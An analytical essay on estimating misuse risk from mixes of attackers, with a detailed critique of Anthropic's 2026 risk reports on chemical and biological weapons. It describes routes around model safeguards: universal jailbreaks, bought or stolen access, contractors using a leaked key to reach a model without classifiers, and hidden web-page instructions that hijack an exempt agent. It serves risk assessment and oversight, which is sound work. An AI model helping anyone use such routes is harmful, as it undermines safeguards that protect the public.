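A company or regulator often has to make a yes-or-no decision. Clymer and colleagues' safety case, for example, requires expected harm to stay below a threshold. The assessor can then calculate which mix of attackers would put the risk exactly at the threshold and judge whether the real mix is likely to be worse.

Suppose the limit in the three-type example is 0.1 incidents a year. The 100 novices contribute 0.004, and each skilled attacker adds 0.0993, so the break-even number is

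$$N^* = \frac{0.1-0.004}{0.0993} \approx 0.97$$

The decision therefore depends on whether to expect more or less than about one skilled attacker a year. That is still hard to judge, but much easier than choosing a number between zero and ten. With no skilled attackers, it would take about 2,550 novices to reach the limit.

An assessor can also use break-even numbers to judge the effect of better safeguards. Safeguards that halve the testers' success rate raise the break-even number of skilled attackers only from 0.97 to 1.07. This improvement is unlikely to change the decision unless the assessor can tell whether the true number of skilled attackers is above or below one.

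The same method works for the 200-request example, in which each attempt adds about 0.00045 expected successes a year with safeguards in place. If the limit were 0.01, the break-even number would be 22 attempts a year. The example assumes ten, so the true number could be twice as high without changing the decision.

A break-even number can look more certain than it is, because it depends on every other assumption. If a skilled attacker who gets through causes 0.02 incidents instead of 0.1, the break-even number rises from 0.97 to 4.8. The break-even number also doesn't show how bad the outcome would be if the true value were on the wrong side of it. An assessor should calculate it for several values of the other uncertain inputs and see whether the decision changes.

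### Rankings that hold for every mix

Sometimes the assessor only needs to know which of two sets of safeguards is better. If one is harder to get past at every level of skill and effort, it ranks first under any fixed mix. The difference in expected harm between safeguards A and B is

$$H_B-H_A = \sum_i N_i h_i\,(g_{i,B}-g_{i,A})$$

Numbers of attackers and harm per success can't be negative, so if every $g_{i,B}$ is at least as large as $g_{i,A}$, B can't come out safer than A. The table compares A, the safeguards in the original example, with B, which testers get past twice as often. It also compares C, which is good at stopping novices, with D, which is better at stopping skilled attackers. Every mix of attackers includes 100 novices.

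| Safeguards | Novices who get past | Skilled attackers who get past | Harm with no skilled attackers | Harm with 2 | Harm with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9% | 99.3% | 0.004 | 0.203 | 0.997 |
| B | 7.7% | Nearly 100% | 0.008 | 0.208 | 1.008 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.001 | 0.181 | 0.901 |
| D | 10% | 50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.510 |

A carries less risk than B in every column, so a developer choosing between them doesn't need to estimate the mix of attackers. The mix still determines how much the choice matters, since A halves the risk when there are no skilled attackers but cuts it by only 1 percent when there are ten.

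Whether C or D is safer depends on the mix of skilled attackers and novices. C is ten times safer if there are no skilled attackers, but D is safer if there are two or more. They are equally safe when there is one skilled attacker for every 444 novices. The comparison depends only on the ratio of skilled attackers to novices, so the assessor doesn't need to know the total number of attackers.

Curves can also cross as attackers put in more effort. In the formula that Feng and colleagues use to forecast repeated attacks, a higher $\alpha$ means that the attack success rate climbs faster with more tries. Suppose one system answers 30 percent of harmful requests within 20 tries and has an $\alpha$ of 0.1, while another answers only 10 percent but has an $\alpha$ of 0.4. The second system looks three times safer at 20 tries, but the curves cross at about 46. By 1,000 tries, the second system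 answers 81 percent of the requests, compared with 53 percent for the first. Feng and colleagues use the word "fragile" for the idea that rankings stay the same at every number of tries.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting results at several levels of effort where possible. An assessor also needs these results to check whether curves cross. Curves that don't cross within 40 hours of testing might still cross at 200. So a claim that one system is safer under every mix of attackers holds only for mixes in which nobody tries for longer than the testers did, unless the assessor has a good reason to extend the curves.

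The guarantee also requires the mix of attackers to stay the same whichever safeguards the developer chooses, but attackers may respond to that choice, and the developer may also change who has access. Anterola and colleagues represent different ways of releasing a model with a single multiplier on AI-enabled harm, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for models that anyone can download. One multiplier is enough only if restrictions affect all attackers equally. Suppose identity checks in the three-type example keep out 90 percent of the casual users and novices but only one of the two skilled attackers. The number of attackers falls by 90 percent, but expected harm falls by only 51 percent. If the developer assumed that harm had also fallen by 90 percent and relaxed its other safeguards to match, the release could be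 more dangerous than before.

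## Checking a published assessment: Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

The same checks work on a real assessment. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rates the company's contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argues for this rating in words and gives no number of attackers, but the argument is detailed enough to work out which attackers the company has in mind, give them rough weights, and see which different assumption would change the rating.

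### The attackers in the February argument

Anthropic considers individuals and small groups with limited resources, and gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It expects an attacker's project to take months, and a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. A jailbreak that works for one afternoon, or that makes the model's answers much worse, would therefore be of little use to the attacker. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that keep the answers specific and correct.

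On this view, the most likely successful attacker finds such a jailbreak by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". Anthropic lists seven less likely routes and redacts one. In the other six, the attacker finds a jailbreak alone, buys one, exploits a customer Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers, steals the model, uses a copy someone else stole, or pieces together help from answers to harmless-looking questions. Anthropic describes these routes with words such as "plausible" and "unlikely", but gives no probabilities.

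So the typical attacker in this argument is patient, knows little biology, isn't especially good at jailbreaking, and has neither black-market contacts nor a job at an exempted organisation. Anthropic admits it doesn't know whether real attackers are like this. It says test scores are hard to translate into real-world help, and the first reason it gives is uncertainty about attackers' characteristics and skill levels. It also mentions that experts disagree about how much hands-on know-how matters, and that it has to test harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

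### How rare public jailbreaks are

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". As of February 2026, it knew of no such jailbreak since launching its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. An average of more than 100 active hackers a month have taken part, trying to get answers to eight biological questions. Anthropic also pays contractors to search the dark web for jailbreaks on sale. The bounty and outside red teams privately found jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though fixes took longer than it had hoped.

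Nine months without a public jailbreak doesn't rule out the original forecast. If jailbreaks appear at random at a steady rate, and Anthropic notices every one, that record is still consistent with up to four a year at the 95 percent confidence level. If each of those four took nine days to fix, jailbreaks would be available for 36 days a year, or 1 day in 10. With two-day fixes, they would be available only 1 day in 46, so the speed of repair matters as much as the number of discoveries.

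Anthropic may also have missed some jailbreaks. Its contractors found none in private spaces, but Anthropic concedes that this may be because they couldn't get into those spaces. It had also scaled back its offline monitoring, which checks past traffic and could reveal jailbreaks in use, because the results weren't actionable enough. The bounty attracts people who are willing to sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell to Anthropic, and Anthropic acknowledges that it would become less effective if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere.

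Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter review of the company's August report, concludes from it that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. He doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible. If he is right, the bounty's 100 hackers a month are missing a lot that one skilled team can find, so the lack of bounty reports is weak evidence about skilled attackers. Comparing the two groups' lists of jailbreaks would give a rough idea of how many neither has found.

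### Putting weights on the routes

For each route, let $w_r$ be the chance that an attacker gets enough help that way, and $q_r$ the share of an unprotected model's help that survives. If we count each attacker under one route only, the share of the unprotected model's risk that remains is

$$\sum_r w_r\,q_r$$

The weights below are made up to fit Anthropic's wording. They leave out the redacted route and combine the two routes that involve a stolen model.

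| Route | Anthropic's judgement | $w_r$ | $q_r$ | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public universal jailbreak | Most likely route, but such jailbreaks are rare | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Finds a jailbreak alone | Plausible | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Buys a jailbreak | Unlikely | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Exploits an exempted customer | Unlikely, though not implausible | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Uses a stolen model | Unlikely, and very hard for most attackers | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
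| Asks harmless-looking questions | Unlikely | 1% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Total | Very low but not negligible | | | 2.7% |

To convert the total into expected deaths, we need an estimate of the risk without safeguards. Anthropic cites Righetti's analysis as preliminary evidence that AI could make attacks more likely, but doesn't use its numbers. Righetti estimated that AI that taught laboratory skills and helped plan attacks would cause about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. If 2.7 percent of that remains, the expected toll is about 320 deaths a year. This figure is at least as uncertain as Righetti's model, but it gives us a baseline for the following changes.

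| Change to the assumptions | Risk left | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 320 |
| Jailbreaks don't make answers worse | 4.5% | 530 |
| One attacker in ten finds a jailbreak alone | 7.2% | 860 |
| One attacker in ten gets access without classifiers | 12% | 1,500 |
| One day of access is enough, with one public jailbreak a year | 13% | 1,500 |
| One day of access is enough, with four public jailbreaks a year | 33% | 4,000 |

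The last two rows apply to an attacker who keeps looking for 90 days. With one public jailbreak a year, appearing at a random time, this attacker has a 22 percent chance of seeing one. With four a year, a rate still consistent with the clean record, the chance is 63 percent.

The meaning of the old forecast also depends on how long an attacker needs access. Suppose jailbreaks are available on one day in five, at random. An attacker who needs help on 30 different days out of 90 has a 0.2 percent chance of getting it, while one who needs a single day is almost certain to get it. A developer that met its forecast exactly could therefore have stopped nearly all attackers or almost none.

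Anthropic says it can't be confident about whether a non-expert could, for example, get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It expects attackers with months to spend to benefit far more from sustained help. If this is wrong, Anthropic says it would be less confident, but the safeguards would still reduce risk because the classifiers also try to block brief requests and many jailbreaks seem to degrade the answers.

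One of Anthropic's experiments comes close to testing this case. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Participants who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet. Access to the model improved the plans, but every plan still contained critical failures. This supports Anthropic's assumption for that model. The February report mainly covers a newer and more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic didn't repeat the trial.

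According to Mowshowitz's review, Anthropic's August report says that a single interaction is unlikely to help an attacker much because the models have poor strategic judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help probably raises the risk more, but objects that this reasoning assumes attackers lack strategy. He argues that they might instead lack one piece of technical knowledge, or be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve.

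Both could be right about different people. A trained biologist who is missing one technique can perhaps get enough help in an afternoon, but a beginner who needs guidance at every step can't. Assuming that help must last for weeks therefore partly assumes how skilled attackers are, which Anthropic says it doesn't know. If a tenth of attackers needed only one answer, the four-a-year case would add about 3 percentage points to the remaining risk, roughly doubling it.

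### Fifty thousand contractors outside the filters

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to 15 July, rates this category as low but not negligible. It also revises the February rating from very low to low. A major reason was a gap in the safeguards that was already open when Anthropic published the first report.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of anything they would have flagged, so nobody could review it later without the raw transcripts.

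Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic says that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with a basic technical background who want a known weapon. It adds that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. The published entries in the February list did not include this route. The closest entry concerned exempted customers, whom Anthropic vets itself.

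The gap changed who could have been an attacker, but probably not the number of attackers. Even if all 50,000 contractors could make a virus and attempted attacks at Righetti's highest rate, 0.3 per million people a year, we would expect 0.014 attempts in eleven months, or about a 1 in 70 chance of one. This estimate treats contractors as a random sample of the population, but attackers who knew about the gap could have applied for the work, and the risk would then depend on how many of them knew. Anthropic itself hadn't noticed the gap, so it seems unlikely that anyone joined because of it, but a contractor could have discovered it by accident.

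Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations about material with both legitimate and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

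The sample of red-teaming transcripts is the weaker part of this check. An attacker who had taken a job as a red-teamer would have left transcripts in that group, where harmful questions look normal. Finding no bad transcripts in a sample of 30 is consistent, at the 95 percent level, with as many as 34 bad ones among all 378. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job for a company of Anthropic's size, although it may be impossible to tell a red-teamer who wants the answer from one who only wants to know whether the model will give it.

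Anthropic also argues that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk because most conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the document, explains Anthropic's reasoning that real help with a weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. The February argument depends on the same assumption, so both arguments fail if short interactions are enough. Short conversations also don't rule out sustained use. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so one of them could have asked dozens of relevant questions over several months without having a long conversation. Anthropic could test this by checking whether the flagged transcripts came from a few people or many.

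A smaller incident involved the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and for about two weeks they could use Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology, so they didn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. Mowshowitz remarks that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used access without classifiers rather than worded a request so that the classifiers missed it.

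Anthropic changed its rating even though it had found no attackers. It reasoned that the discovery makes other, similar gaps more likely. That seems right, so an assessment should include a route for failures that nobody has noticed yet. In the earlier table, such a route raises risk more than fourfold if it gives one attacker in ten access without classifiers, however well the classifiers do in red-team tests.

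In one case, Anthropic does use evidence about a large group of attackers to estimate the risk from a small one. The attacker in this case plants hidden instructions in web pages to hijack an AI agent that is exempt from the classifiers, then uses the agent for weapons work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that many people would like to hijack agents just to get free computing, which is an easier goal. As far as anyone knows, nobody has managed this on a significant scale, so a would-be terrorist probably can't either. This is a good kind of argument because failures among thousands of motivated people are informative even if none of them wants a weapon. But it would be weaker if those people have easier ways to get free computing, such as stolen access keys.

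### Multiplying guesses about novel weapons

Anthropic treats novel weapons, engineered to do far more damage than Covid-19, as a separate threat. The assumed attackers are moderately well-resourced programmes, possibly backed by experts or states. The February report rated this risk as low with substantial uncertainty. It argued that an attempt, its success and the weapon's use were each plausible but highly unlikely to all happen. Mowshowitz reports the probability ranges that Anthropic gave for these three steps in August, and the table shows their product.

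| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| An actor tries to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The totals in Mowshowitz's account run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. These match the last row exactly, so they imply about ten actors who each make one attempt, or five who each make two. The account gives no count of actors, and one of Mowshowitz's complaints is "how many 'threat actors'?" If there could be anywhere from 3 to 30 actors, the range widens from 400-fold to 4,000-fold.

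Even the 400-fold range is hard to use. The February report quotes an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion in economic damage and lost health and life. If a novel weapon did ten times as much damage, which according to Mowshowitz is the least Anthropic expects, the expected loss would be between $0.8 billion and $320 billion a year. A government might reasonably do far more about the higher figure than the lower one, but Anthropic describes the whole range as low risk.

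Both extremes require all three guesses to be at the same end of their ranges. If the guesses are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the combinations lie between about 1 in 5,400 and 1 in 180, a 30-fold range. But the guesses may well be correlated, since a state that expects to succeed is more likely to try.

Mowshowitz thinks most of the inputs are too low. If an actor believes success is possible, a 1 to 10 percent chance that it tries seems low given the historical record of large nations. The chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and an actor may make several attempts. The figure for use also looks too low, especially if it includes accidents. Mowshowitz objects to treating 1 in 50 as the high end when the whole threat model is so uncertain, and would put the risk higher even without AI. Even a risk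 of 2 percent per decade would make this threat extremely important.

Anthropic's own February report supports the first objection, because it says there is credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. If one of them is already trying to build a weapon far worse than Covid-19, its first step has a probability of 100 percent, and that programme alone contributes between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. At the high end, that equals the total for all ten actors in the table. An existing programme may have less ambitious aims, which would lower the figure. An assessor who knows of specific programmes should still estimate each one separately instead of giving every actor the same 1 to 10 percent.

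Choosing a ten-year limit also lowers the total. A finished weapon still exists after a decade, and at a 20 percent chance of use per decade, the chance of use within 30 years is 49 percent.

Evidence about the second step, success with AI's help, comes partly from experts who test the models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's later finding that this model can't replace the specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need. The finding depends mostly on experts' judgements of the model's strategy, ideas and technical guidance. MCNAIR notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Even if ten experts all judge a model inadequate, at the 95 percent confidence level up to a quarter of all such experts could still disagree.

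Anthropic also changed its policy's threshold for this threat from AI that could "significantly help" such actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give these actors significant help but don't meet the new threshold. A team that already has most of the expertise it needs may benefit a lot from help that wouldn't replace an expert. The new wording therefore leaves out some of the more capable attackers, who probably account for most of the risk.

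### Evidence on who the real users are

Anthropic's September report on misuse also covers worrying biological work done with its models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period and described five cases in detail. The people involved were working scientists who had got around regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their research, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they intended harm.

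Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the findings before publication, was less hesitant. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him describing the cases as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". At a steady rate, 35 efforts in 30 days would be about 425 a year, although this would count a long project more than once. Eight or nine of those would be weapons work if the share were 2 percent, but hundreds would be if Weber's description fits most of them. The estimated number of attackers therefore depends mostly on a judgement about intent that the company says it can't make.

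These scientists need less guidance than the non-experts in the February argument, so a brief jailbreak could help them more. But the sample probably overstates their share of attackers, because beginners whose questions resemble a student's are harder to notice.

The person Google described is closer to the novice Anthropic worried about in February. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that, by Google's account, someone had tried to get its Gemini model to produce a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. Such an undisguised request is easy to detect and presumably easy to refuse. The developers' formal definitions differ less than these cases do (OpenAI's "novice" is much like Anthropic's CB-1 actor), so two companies can assume similar attackers and still see quite different ones in practice.

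Outside reviewers could test these assumptions. METR did this for another part of the February report, on AI that automates research. METR had access to unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating for that risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can require an outside review of the August report, but The Next Web notes that the trust hadn't asked for one.

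### Questions to ask about any such report

- How many attackers of each type does the company expect, and how many attempts does it expect each to make?
- How long does each type need access to the model, and what test result would change the company's mind about that?
- What probability does the company give to each way around the safeguards, including a failure that nobody has noticed?
- Who searched for jailbreaks, for how many hours, and how many did more than one group find?
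- What range of yearly probabilities does a word like "low" stand for?
- Does the rating describe the risk that the company adds or the total risk?
- What number of attackers would be enough to change the decision, as in a break-even test, and would the company notice if there were that many?
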